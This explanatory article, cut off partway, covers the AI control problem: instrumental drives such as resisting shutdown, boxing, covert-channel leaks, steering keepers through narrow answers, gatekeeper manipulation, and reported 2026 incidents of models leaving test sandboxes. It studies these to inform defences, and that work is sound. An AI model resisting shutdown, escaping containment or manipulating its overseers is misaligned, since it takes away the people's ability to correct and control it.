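# Can humans control a smarter-than-human AI? Boxing, tripwires, off switches, merger and the arguments against them

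## The control problem and where it came from

The control problem is the question of how the makers of a superintelligence can ensure that it does not act against their interests. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking. Between the 1960s and the mid-2010s, mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists proposed isolating the machine, limiting it to answering questions, fitting alarms that shut it down, keeping an off switch within reach, rewarding it for good behaviour, using other machines to guard it, and merging human minds with it.

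The basic question is how a less capable party can keep authority over a more capable one. People already face mild versions of it. A buyer who hires an agent to find a house cannot tell how many houses the agent looked at, and the agent cares more about the fee than about whether the buyer will be happy there. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which the two parties' interests differ and the agent knows things the principal does not. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used this frame in *Superintelligence* (2014), as John Danaher explains in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Bostrom saw two such problems in any project to build a superintelligence. The sponsors have to make sure the engineers serve the sponsors' interests, which is hard in familiar ways. The engineers then have to control the machine, and this second task is the control problem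 proper.

The usual remedies for a misbehaving agent are audits, courts and pay in company shares. They work because someone on the principal's side can, with effort, understand what the agent did, which can't be assumed when the agent is a superintelligence.

### Four terms

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) sets a demanding standard for superintelligence. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue falls short because it was good at only one thing. The scientific community can do things that no single scientist could, but it also falls short, because it is too loosely joined to count as one intellect and nobody can hold a conversation with it.

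A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, and the machine tries to make that number as high as it can. A chess robot might score one point for every game it wins. Because outcomes are uncertain, the machine multiplies each outcome's score by its probability, adds up the results for each available action, and takes the action with the highest total (its "expected utility"). In his *AGI-08 Talk* (given in 2008, transcript published in 2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that powerful machines of almost any design would converge on this pattern, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and fuel without ever ending up better off.

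An instrumental goal is one that is useful for almost any final aim. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) mentions the everyday example of filing a tax return, which hardly anyone wants to do for its own sake but which averts trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else a person wants. For a machine, the usual examples are staying switched on and gaining resources.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine ability caused by machines designing better machines. If a program can write a slightly better program, the successor should be better at writing the next one. Whether the improvements keep accelerating depends on how quickly they get harder to find. Bostrom thought in 2003 that going from roughly human ability to superintelligence might take days. Sotala and Yampolskiy's 2015 survey of the field's proposals, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, lists other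 ways ability could jump suddenly, such as a conceptual breakthrough that lets the same AI run on far less hardware, so its owners can run many copies.

### From Butler to Good

The worry that people could lose control of their machines is older than the computer. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, sent a letter to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name Cellarius. In the letter, printed as *Darwin Among the Machines*, he argued that people were creating their own successors by giving machines more power and more self-regulation every day. Butler expected humans to become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. He thought the machines would treat people well because they would need human help to reproduce. He still called for "war to the death" against every machine, and added that anyone who thought this impossible was showing that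 human servitude had already begun.

It is hard to know how seriously to take this. But Butler had described how humans could lose control without any rebellion by the machines. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a sober modern version, in which machines start out as obedient tools, take over more and more decisions, and become ever harder to replace, even if they stop obeying. Butler's reassurance that the machines would be kind holds only while they depend on humans, as he partly noticed himself, and that dependence ends when machines can make machines without help.

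In a 1951 BBC broadcast, Alan Turing said people might keep thinking machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, but that humanity should still feel humbled. In another talk from about the same year, he said machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that at some stage people should expect them to take control, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline by lukeprog (2012), lists this talk as its earliest entry for a quick passage from machine intelligence to machine takeover. Turing gave little detail about how people would lose control.

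Some of the control problem comes from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines). In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the belief that a machine can only do what its makers put into it. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, checkers programs could already beat the people who had written them. He also argued that a machine could escape its operators' control by being faster than them, even if it was no cleverer. People may understand what it was doing only after it has finished, so their criticism has no effect until "long after it is relevant".

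Wiener then argued that controlling a machine requires timely information as well as a means of stopping it. A patient with locomotor ataxia can have sound muscles and still be unable to stand, because he cannot sense his body's position. Similarly, an operator can have his hand on a working off switch and not know that it is time to press it. With a fast machine, the operator loses timely information before he loses the ability to stop it.

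Wiener concluded from this that anyone who cannot interfere once the machine is running must make certain beforehand that its purpose matches what people want and is not just "a colorful imitation of it". An automatic bottle factory told to maximise production may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. A machine trained for nuclear war on a war game with badly chosen rules for victory may win on points at the cost of national survival.

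Wiener also compared the machine to a slave. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He thought many clever Greek slaves must have ended up controlling their Roman masters. This argument is weaker than the one about speed, because a Greek slave had human interests of his own before he was enslaved. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose highest goal is to serve humanity and which has no wish to liberate itself. If that is right, intelligence alone does not produce disobedience, and whether a machine obeys depends on its goals.

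The British statistician I. J. Good, who had broken German codes with Turing during the war, connected the question of control to the intelligence explosion. By 1959 he was writing that the important thing would be to give such machines the aim of serving human beings. His 1962 essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the cost, and then, for a little more, one with that of a baby Newton. People would educate this last machine, teach it how it is made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then advance explosively, and the machines, "properly 'motivated'", could give useful political and economic advice. Good also answered the objection that a machine without pleasure or pain cannot have motives. He replied that a homing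 missile behaves as if it had them, and that machines might feel pleasure and pain after all.

Good thought a selfish machine might not care to design the better machine that would replace it, so he proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He also saw that several machines might come into conflict. He called the machines "futuristic oracles" and wanted the world to end up with a single one, which the United Nations would control. If America and Russia built the first two, the machines could hold a summit conference by satellite link and would presumably decide to join themselves into one. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978. Good worried here much more about machines fighting one another than about a machine defying its owners, and he did not explain how the United Nations would control an oracle that had far surpassed human scientists.

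*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man. Good argued that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and an intelligence explosion would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". James Barrat notes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the passage often leave out this condition.

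The proviso is circular. Good did not expect people to work out the method of control themselves, so the machine has to supply it. But its advice is worth taking only if the machine is honest and obliging, and in that case its owners already have what the method was meant to secure, at least for now. A machine that is not docile may recommend a method that leaves it free, and its owners, being less intelligent, are badly placed to find the flaw.

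The owners could loosen this circle by acting only on advice they can check for themselves, as a mathematician can check a proof she would never have found. This helps where checking is much easier than discovering, but checking takes human time, which brings back Wiener's problem. Alternatively, they could settle the machine's goals before asking for its advice, as Bostrom proposed in 2003. He would let a superintelligence work out what people would want on long reflection, but he insisted that its designers first choose its top goal well. He thought the machine would then keep a good goal, because switching to another would make the original goal less likely to be achieved. The machine would keep a bad goal for the same reason, so the designers would have to choose correctly the first time.

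The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge thought Good had not followed his own idea through. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), he wrote that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Good himself lost confidence, and in 1970 he warned that a machine might make it impossible for anyone to switch it off. His 1965 paper had opened by saying that the survival of man depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat found among his papers, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would prevent anyone from stopping the machines.

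### Conflict without malice

None of this requires a machine that hates people. Bostrom's best-known illustration, in the 2003 paper, is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It resists any attempt to change that goal, and turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The problem is the same as in Wiener's bottle factory, but the factory's owner can close the plant after losing his money, while the more capable paperclip machine can foresee that somebody will try to shut it down. People come to harm because they are in the way or, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky put it in a line quoted by Sotala and Yampolskiy, because "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

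In 2012 Bostrom argued that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis, and it was his answer to the objection that a highly intelligent machine wouldn't pursue a goal as stupid as making paperclips. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, so a being could have plenty of it and still lack whatever else it takes to care about the right things. The thesis concerns what is possible and doesn't imply that paperclip machines are likely, although Bostrom did think a simple goal would probably be easier to build in than a humane one.

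Omohundro's argument explains why the problem should not be limited to machines that make paperclips. He chose chess as his example because it sounds harmless. His shortest version appears in Omohundro (2016), *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*: if "being turned off means that you play no chess", a machine that wants to play good chess should try to stay on. It doesn't need to fear death to do this. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a robot values only chess wins and expects 1,000 more if it keeps running. Letting its owner switch it off scores 0. If resisting works only half the time and takes effort worth 10 games, it scores 0.5 × 1,000 − 10 = 490, so the robot resists.

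The robot has the same reason to gather resources. It needs computing power and could use money for chess books and tutors, according to *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), on the website of Omohundro's company, Self-Aware Systems. Making copies of itself and spreading them out would also make it more secure. It has reason to protect its utility function from tampering too, since it would win fewer games of chess if someone reprogrammed it to love checkers. Bostrom's list of these common instrumental goals adds better thinking and better technology. Even a modest final goal may not eliminate them. A machine told to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring equipment to verify the count and check that each paperclip meets the specification, as long as the extra checking didn't use up anything it values.

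Omohundro used "drives" to mean tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them, which leaves room for designers to do so. Bostrom noted that an agent may gain too little from expansion to justify the resources it takes if it faces rivals of similar power or lacks efficient technology. A machine may also have a reason to remove humans without expecting the attempt to be worthwhile. Shulman (2010), *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that the choice depends on what the machine expects from cooperation compared with aggression, including aggression that fails. If p is its chance of winning, it attacks only when p × (value of winning) + (1 − p) × (value of losing) exceeds the value of cooperating. People could therefore lower the risk by building machines with wants that are easy to satisfy. But p rises with the machine's ability, so a machine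 that cooperates now may stop cooperating after an intelligence explosion.

Some critics reject this account entirely. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a 2018 blog post from Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, interprets Omohundro as holding that the end always justifies the means for a goal-seeking system. That fairly describes the chess robot, whose utility function counts only chess, but not a machine whose function also counted harm to people. The question is then whether anyone can write such a function, and Sotala and Yampolskiy report considerable pessimism about this. For example, a machine told to maximise the satisfaction of human preferences might rewire people's brains so that they want only what is easy to provide. The drives argument was also informal for years. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares called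 it intuitively compelling but primarily philosophical, and set out to give it a mathematical model.

### Capability control and motivational control

If the danger comes from great ability combined with the wrong goal, a designer can limit what the machine is able to do (capability control) or shape its goals (motivational control). Bostrom's 2014 book made this division standard, though he called the second kind "motivation selection". He held that either kind must be in place before the machine becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it may be too strong for anyone to impose limits on it.

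The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, divided constraints into internal and external ones. Internal constraints are part of the machine's design and cover both its abilities and its values. External constraints govern its contact with people. His main example of these, which dw2blog's *The leakproof singularity* (2009) reports from a talk, is creating the machine inside a simulated world. Chalmers therefore puts a machine with deliberately weak faculties in the same category as one with kind intentions, while Bostrom puts them in different categories. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) narrowed the subject to the oracle, a machine built only to answer questions, and considered both physical restraints on it and ways to shape its motives.

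Sotala and Yampolskiy kept something like Chalmers's two groups, external constraints and internal design, and added a third for what society might do, such as regulation. They also put merging with machines in the third group. It fits poorly in the other two because it changes humans without determining the machines' abilities or goals. Their medium-term shortlist drew on all three groups: regulation, merging, confinement, oracles and deliberate motivational weaknesses. For the long term, they preferred machines that learn human values or have human-like minds.

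The table follows Bostrom's division and adds merging.

| Option | What the makers do | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing | Isolate the machine so that it acts only through channels they allow | Capability |
| Incentives | Arrange rewards or surroundings so that cooperation pays | Capability (disputed) |
| Stunting | Limit its speed, memory, knowledge or reasoning | Capability |
| Tripwires | Install checks that stop it at a forbidden act or danger sign | Capability |
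| Direct specification | Write its rules or goals out in full | Motivational |
| Domesticity | Give it modest aims, such as only answering questions | Motivational |
| Indirect normativity | Give it a procedure for working out good goals | Motivational |
| Augmentation | Start from a mind with decent motives and make it smarter | Motivational |
| Merging | Join human minds to machines | Neither; societal for Sotala and Yampolskiy |

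The boundary between the two kinds is unclear. Danaher found it confusing that Bostrom classed incentives as capability control, which is understandable because a reward leaves the machine's abilities unchanged and works only because the machine wants it. Oracles are also hard to classify. A machine may only answer questions because it has no other way to act or because it has no other aim, and an observer can't tell which until someone gives it another way to act.

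## Confining the machine: sealed hardware, narrow channels and simulated worlds

Boxing, also called confinement, means isolating a machine so that it affects the world only through channels its operators allow. In the usual picture, the machine runs on a computer with no network connection and no robot arms, and it communicates through a text screen that only a few people may read.

Boxing appeals to people who doubt that anyone can write down good goals for a machine, because a good enough box would hold a machine with any goals. But *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 chapter on control, points out that a machine has to interact with the world to be useful, and that small interactions are hard to eliminate. So the dispute over boxing is mostly about how narrow the keepers can make the remaining channel, and how much a superintelligence could do through it.

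### The confinement problem

The idea of confining a machine comes from computer security. Butler Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how someone can run a program he does not trust on data he wants to keep secret. Suppose a customer gives his income figures to a tax program that somebody else wrote. A wrong answer would be evidence that the program had miscalculated his tax, but he would probably never find out if it secretly passed his income to its owner. The confinement problem is how to stop a program from passing information to anyone except the customer who runs it.

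The program can remember the data and hand it over the next time its owner runs it, so Lampson required a confined program to keep no memory from one call to the next. It can also write the data to a file that its owner can open. Less obviously, it could encode the income figures in the amount of the customer's bill, since the owner has to receive a copy. A fixed format for bills cuts this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but Lampson thought that cutting it to zero would take more far-reaching measures. The program could even vary how hard it works the computer, so that another program on the same computer could read a message from the changes in performance. This signal would be faint and noisy, but information theory provides codes that get a message through reliably as long as the effect on performance isn't zero, although the message may travel very slowly.

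Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel, since the program has a proper reason to use it. He called the computer's performance a covert channel, because nobody meant it to carry information. Total isolation, in which the program never calls on any other program, would close every channel, but he found this "quite impractical", since even routine requests to the operating system can leak. He proposed instead that the customer decide in advance everything the program puts into these channels. The customer would work out the bill from a published price list, and the operating system would slow the program down or add dummy disk activity until its effect on performance matched a pattern the customer had chosen. A customer who found this too expensive could accept some leakage and cap its rate.

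Lampson admitted that there was probably no rigorous way to find every channel in even a moderately complex system. Two years later Steven Lipner replied that designers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little overhead. According to Purdue University lecture slides on his paper, closing the covert channels seemed to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty".

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy applied these ideas to AI in *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011), which defined an AI confinement problem and proposed a protocol for a more secure box. His later essay, *The AI containment problem*, gives the example of a machine that sends Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan. He thought secure long-term confinement of a superintelligence was unlikely, but hoped his protocol would give researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution.

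Lampson's customer is happy to receive the program's answers and worries only that a third party might receive something too. With a superintelligence, however, the person who reads the answers is in danger himself, because the machine may use them to influence him. Even if engineers closed every covert channel, they would have to leave the text screen open, because the machine is useless if no one can read its answers. Work on covert channels can't establish that those answers are safe to read, but it still matters because a hidden link to another computer might let the machine escape without persuading anyone.

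### Walls and resets

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's 2012 paper on oracles considered a box with several layers. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, summarizes them. The most basic layer is physical. The machine sits in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and its keepers may fill the cage with inert gas or pump out the air. They give the machine no manipulators and little or no control over anything with moving parts, so that it can't start building tools. They can also bury the installation in a concrete bunker and surround it with explosives, which a willing gatekeeper (the person who talks to the machine and could release it) can set off.

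The companion paper prefers "dumb" precautions to clever ones. A superintelligence might conceivably use a blinking light to hack a very advanced lock, but it could not kick down a wall without limbs. An electronic lock responds to signals, so some signal may open it, and a more sophisticated lock gives the machine more places to look for one. A concrete wall responds only to force, and engineers know how walls behave, whereas they seldom know everything a complicated program will do.

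A dumb barrier such as a wall cannot distinguish a useful answer from a harmful one, so a person or a program has to decide which answers leave the box, and the machine's output could influence either one. According to the companion paper, even the best physical box leaves the machine free to attempt social engineering, which means manipulating people instead of equipment to get what it wants. Physical isolation is still worth having, since a superintelligence with access to a factory would have many other ways out.

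The keepers can also reset the machine to a saved state after each answer, so that it remembers nothing of the exchange. This applies Lampson's rule against memory to AI. It prevents some long-term plans, such as learning a keeper's weaknesses over a hundred conversations. The companion paper ranks resetting above nested simulations and above restricting what the machine can read.

Even after a reset, the keepers remember the machine's earlier answers, and their questions can reveal them. A question that begins by quoting last week's answer tells the machine what it said and how people reacted. A machine restored to the same state also reasons the same way each time, so a plan it thinks of once may occur to it again after every reset. It may then carry out one small part on each occasion without remembering the others. Resetting also makes the machine less useful, because it can't build on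 its own work unless the keepers feed that work back in.

### How much an answer can carry

A stricter box limits what the machine can say. The companion paper describes a machine that can answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". Each answer carries at most log₂ 3 bits of information, or about 1.6. A thousand answers carry at most about 1,585 bits, which is 198 bytes, or about 35 English words in ordinary computer text. A machine that needs a long and subtle conversation to win somebody over would have to spread it across many thousands of questions.

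Allowing richer answers quickly loosens the limit. If the machine may state a probability as one of a thousand values, each answer carries about 10 bits, as much as six three-way answers. According to the companion paper, the keepers will need fewer follow-up questions, which may partly offset the increase.

The limit also assumes that nothing except the chosen word gets out. If the machine can choose in which second of a minute its answer appears, the timing can carry log₂ 60, or about 5.9 bits, more than three times as much as the answer itself. The keepers can prevent this with Lampson's remedy, releasing every answer a fixed time after the question so that the timing carries no information.

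These sums measure the size of a message, but even a very small message can have large effects. Suppose the keepers ask whether each of 20 candidate drugs will work. The machine knows that five will, but it says "yes" only to one that requires a large automated laboratory to produce, and "undetermined" to the others. Its "yes" is true, and nobody can easily prove that it knew more about the rest. The 20 answers carried less than 32 bits in total, about as much as a four-letter word, and they led the company to build the laboratory. The keepers could forbid the machine to hold back what it knows, but it would still have to judge when it was sure enough to say "yes", and it could favor one answer in close cases. The companion paper therefore warns that a machine with three answers can still push human development in a direction it chooses.

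The keepers have some protection because they choose the questions. To steer them, the machine must know enough about the outside world to predict what they will do with each answer, and it must wait for a question that suits its purpose. Those conditions may well fail for a question in pure mathematics, but they are easier to meet for questions about medicine, weapons or the economy, where people would most want a superintelligence's help.

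A narrow channel also restricts useful information. A 200,000-byte technical design would take about a million three-way answers to transmit. Keepers who wanted the design would be under constant pressure to widen the channel, and each widening would give the machine more opportunity to influence them.

### Vinge's fast prisoner

Another argument against boxing is that a fast machine has a long time to plan each message, however little it can send. Vinge (1993) made this argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, replying to the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought people could confine superhuman machines physically or by rules, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being shut in a house with a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. One minute for the masters is almost two years for the prisoner, so if a master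 takes ten minutes to read a message and type a reply, the prisoner has 19 years to plan the next one. Vinge had little doubt that within a few years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that also happened to set him free. Vinge concluded that "confinement is intrinsically impractical".

The prisoner in this story thinks faster than his masters but is no cleverer. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity" and expected a machine whose only advantage was speed to burn out after a few weeks of outside time, which would be more than 50,000 years for the machine at the speed the story assumes. Strong superhumanity would be a difference in the quality of thought. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years would ever reach a human insight, and a strongly superhuman machine might differ from people in a similar way. If a prisoner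 who is only faster can talk his way out, a cleverer one should find it easier.

Vinge's argument shows that the prisoner has plenty of time to think, but it is less convincing that time is enough, because extra thinking helps less when he lacks information. He learns about his masters only from what they send him, and at one message every ten minutes, 19 years pass for him between one new piece of evidence and the next. He can think of thousands of approaches in that time, but he can't find out which of them works without trying one, and a clumsy attempt may put the masters on their guard.

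The keepers also don't have to let the machine run while they read. They can freeze it after each answer and allow it, say, one second of computing for the next. At Vinge's speed, that second still contains more than eleven days of thought, which is a lot for a single reply but far less than 19 years. If they also reset the machine, it can't learn from one exchange to the next. Keepers can therefore remove much of the advantage Vinge described if they accept slower and shallower work from a machine that may have been built for its speed. A competitor who leaves a similar machine running will get results sooner.

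### The leakproof singularity

Chalmers gave the most careful account of why a box can't be perfect. He began with a simulated world inside a computer, where a machine could act freely without being able to act on the real one. In a "leakproof singularity", the whole intelligence explosion would take place in there, while people watched from outside and decided whether the results were safe to let out. The rules of the simulated world would contain no "red pill", which in the film *The Matrix* lets a person leave the simulation. Chalmers then argued that such a world is impossible, or at least pointless. His argument has four premises:

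1. A confined system is useful or interesting only if people can at least observe it.
2. Observing it lets information out of the simulated world, and that information affects the observers.
3. The observers have some way of giving the system more access to the real world.
4. A superintelligence that knows enough about people can work out what they would have to see or hear before they gave it that access.

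A superintelligence that wants to get out and knows enough about people will therefore succeed. Even without holding a conversation, a machine that has read human texts can model human psychology and behave inside its own world in whatever way will make the people watching decide to release it. The experiments with human gatekeepers deal directly with how such persuasion might work.

The first premise is hard to deny. The second is true, but "some information" may be very little. In a later reply to his critics, Chalmers pointed out that the danger of leakage is greatest in simulations that somebody observes. He was discussing superintelligent beings who run millions of simulated universes and only gather statistics at the end, which may be fairly safe for them. Human keepers could likewise look only at a summary, such as the share of simulated worlds in which the machines fought one another.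 But they would learn much less from a summary than from direct observation, and they want to know whether a particular machine is safe to release.

The third premise would no longer hold if people built a box that nobody could open. But Chalmers thought many of the benefits of advanced AI might come from giving it access to the world, so a permanently sealed machine would lose much of its value. Because the fourth premise depends on what the machine knows, he concluded that a leakproof world must stop information from leaking in as well as out. This means the keepers should not talk to the machine or give it any information about themselves.

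Even a simulated world may not be enough, because people designed it. A superintelligence might notice some oddity that reveals the designers' habits or weaknesses. Even without evidence of designers, it might plan for the possibility that they exist. Chalmers wrote of a superintelligence confined in a virtual world that "if it wants to escape, it almost certainly will."

It is uncertain how much a machine could learn from so little. The companion paper from Oxford argues that keepers cannot know how much information they are giving it, because no general method can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data, which is the length of the shortest program that produces it. An innocent-looking question may therefore contain patterns that the keepers have never noticed and a superintelligence would find. For this reason the paper considers restricting input less useful than restricting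 output. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) reports a disagreement on the same point. Yudkowsky speculated that a superintelligent mind could work out much about the world from a very small amount of data, while Dileep George, who co-founded the AI company Vicarious, argued that acquiring knowledge takes a lot of gradual observation.

Nobody can settle that by calculation, since both sides are talking about a mind that doesn't exist yet. The more practical problem is that keepers may have good reasons to let information in. To learn what people value, a machine needs evidence of what they prefer, and the same evidence would help it manipulate them. Babcock and his co-authors raised the possibility that some of this evidence might be enough to learn values from but too little for manipulation, though they expected teaching values to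 conflict with preventing manipulation. The leading AI systems of 2026 learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they have most of this evidence before anyone puts them in a box.

Chalmers still recommended building early systems in virtual worlds, because his pessimism applied to superintelligence. With machines around human level or somewhat above it, he thought it reasonable to expect at least an initial period in which people could observe them without giving them control over anything. Even a leaky virtual world is almost certainly safer than giving a machine a body in the physical world, where it might compete with people for space and energy or hurt them directly. People could leave the early machines in isolation if they turned out badly, or allow limited communication if they turned out well and later give them bodies and access to their own code. Chalmers worried that switching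 off a world of conscious machines would be a form of genocide, but he saw nothing to prevent people from running it more slowly while they worked on other systems.

Virtual worlds have drawbacks too. The machines in them can't become faster or more capable than the host computer allows, and simulating a whole physical world in detail would take enormous processing power. A design that needs less power gives the world simple physics and runs the machines' minds as separate programs. The inhabitants of such a world could examine their own bodies and never find a brain, and Chalmers expected them to conclude, as Descartes did, that mind and matter are different substances. They would also find it harder to reach and improve their own workings, which is an advantage for a designer who wants to prevent an early intelligence explosion.

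### Worlds inside worlds

If an AI might escape one simulated world, its keepers can put that world inside another. The companion paper suggests "fake levels of reality", made by running the AI on a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that runs inside other virtual machines. An AI that breaks out of the innermost level finds itself in another simulation, and its keepers learn that it tries to escape.

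Suppose, for illustration, that the keepers notice half of all breakouts. The machine then has a 50 per cent chance of getting out of one level unseen, but only a 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent, chance of getting out of four. This calculation is right only if each level gives the keepers an independent chance to notice. If all four levels run the same software, they share its flaws, and a machine that has slipped past the first level unnoticed can probably slip past the others in the same way.

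Nesting might also affect what the machine chooses to do. Bostrom's book discusses a machine that thinks it may be in a simulation, so it tries to behave in ways its simulators would reward. Extra levels of simulation would give it more reason to suspect this. But a machine confident that it can recognise the real world would not be deterred, and a superintelligence may be better at detecting a simulation than its keepers are at disguising one.

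Deceiving a machine about its world can also make it less useful. Suppose people want advice on managing a national economy. To keep the machine from realising that its world is fake, they need a convincing simulated economy with realistic workers, firms and governments. But anyone who had such a simulation could test policies in it directly and would have much less need of the machine. If the simulated economy is crude, the machine may notice that it is fake, or may give advice that suits the simulation but fails in the real economy.

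This objection is stronger for questions about the outside world than for other questions. A proof about prime numbers is equally valid in every simulation, and a machine can look for one without knowing that people exist. The companion paper therefore describes fake levels as useful for a highly technical machine that answers highly technical questions. The same machine would be of little use to a government that wanted to predict how voters or foreign leaders would react.

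### Containment as engineering

Most of these arguments ask whether a box could hold a fully developed superintelligence forever. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), by Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, considers an earlier stage. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as a person. A careful team would test such a machine before using it, but the paper points out that testing may itself be dangerous if the machine can tamper with the test or escape during it. To choose a strong enough container, the team needs to know how dangerous the machine is, but it has to run the machine to find out.

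In the 2017 *Guidelines*, Babcock and colleagues agree with the pessimists that containment is "not a long-term solution". They see it as a tool for developing machines that don't need it, such as ones that have learned human values or that help developers find and fix the machines' faults. Developers are unlikely to get either property right on the first attempt, so they need somewhere safe to work in the meantime.

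An air gap, the physical disconnection of a machine from every outside network, is only a first step. It may keep the machine off the internet, but it doesn't stop the machine from falsifying its test results, disabling the programs that monitor it or hiding a copy of itself in the hardware for later. Any of these could convince its makers that they had tested it properly and lead them to release it.

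The paper also examined the software that engineers normally use to isolate untrusted programs. Every major product it covered had a critical flaw discovered within the previous two years, and the rate of discovery suggested that many more remained. According to the paper, people could probably find all the flaws that are easy enough for a human to find, but there is no reason to expect any of this software to withstand a smarter-than-human intelligence. The graphics processors that AI depends on add to the risk, because their control software is complicated and needs privileged access to the hardware. All this supports the preference for dumb barriers, but that preference is hard to follow because a useful AI has to run on a great deal of complex equipment.

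Babcock and his co-authors recognized that people don't use security measures that make their work too difficult, so they sorted containers by how burdensome they are. Light containment consists of convenient measures such as firewalls and ordinary isolation software, which a team might use before it expects to have built anything dangerous. Medium containment is somewhat more burdensome. It might prevent the machine from accumulating information about its researchers between runs, for instance, or confine it to a virtual world with few clues about the real one. Heavy containment is for superintelligence, and it requires a strong theoretical reason to believe that nothing can get around it. One example is a machine that answers only a few yes-or-no questions, in an order that the container securely shuffles. Another is a cryptographic box, which keeps the machine's whole computation encrypted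 while it runs, although someone eventually has to read the decrypted answer.

Most earlier writers had discussed heavy containment, but the *Guidelines* doubt that anyone in a race would use it, because it would make them fall behind. A lighter box that researchers keep switched on may therefore protect people better than a heavier one that they work around. This is sensible advice for the first dangerous machines, but it also means that competition may leave the most capable machines in boxes designed for weaker ones.

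The *Guidelines* recommend defence in depth, with several barriers of different kinds, because any single barrier is likely to contain bugs. The machine can reach an outer barrier only after breaking the ones inside it, and alarms give the developers a chance to shut it down in between. As with nested simulated worlds, each added layer lowers the chance of escape, but barriers of different kinds are less likely to share a flaw. The researcher Alexey Turchin (2021) proposed a similar scheme modelled on safety engineering in nuclear power plants. He thought confinement was a poor solution by itself but could stop some treacherous machines when added to other measures.

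Recent incidents support the case for several layers of defense. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed in a system card, its published account of a model's abilities and risks, that its Claude Mythos Preview model had escaped a restricted test environment after testers told it to try, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026). In other tests that year, the company's models reached real computer systems because someone had mistakenly left an internet connection open in an outside evaluator's environment. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense" where it needed several. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) observed that the models in these incidents seemed to be trying to complete their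 assigned tests rather than pursuing independent goals. A machine can therefore leave a box because its task seems to require it, as well as from the desire for freedom that early writers mostly imagined.

If containment is only a delay, its value depends on what people do in the meantime. The reading-group guide to Bostrom's book compares it to slowing down AI research, which helps while people look for a better solution, but a confined machine could still be overtaken by somebody else's unconfined one. The guide adds that this may be too gloomy, since a confined machine might be nearly as useful as a free one with good goals, or might at least help people reach a more stable situation. Yampolskiy held that keepers should never release a superintelligence, even with reason to believe it is benign. Chalmers was not sure he agreed. He thought someone would probably build an unconfined smarter-than-human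 machine sooner or later, and it would be better if the first one were benign.

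## The human guard and the AI-box experiment

Someone has to read what a boxed machine writes and decide what to do about it. According to the social-engineering argument, this person is the weakest part of the box. Engineers can strengthen the rest of the box, but the person will still make mistakes, compete with other people and sometimes change his mind.

People can open the box by mistake, without being manipulated, as when someone left an internet connection open during the 2026 tests of Anthropic's models. A company may also open it on purpose if it expects a rival to release a similar machine next month and wants to go first. The machine can encourage this by arguing that a less careful team will soon release something worse, and that only a free machine could stop it.

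A superintelligence could also promise the keeper a fortune or a cure for his sick child, or argue that it is wrong to imprison a thinking being that has harmed nobody. Some of these offers might be genuine, which would make them harder to refuse, since people would have built the machine to get things like cures and wealth. The keeper would also have to refuse every time, because giving in once would be enough to release the machine. Suppose he has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving in during any conversation. If the conversations are independent, his chance of giving in at least once in a thousand of them is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

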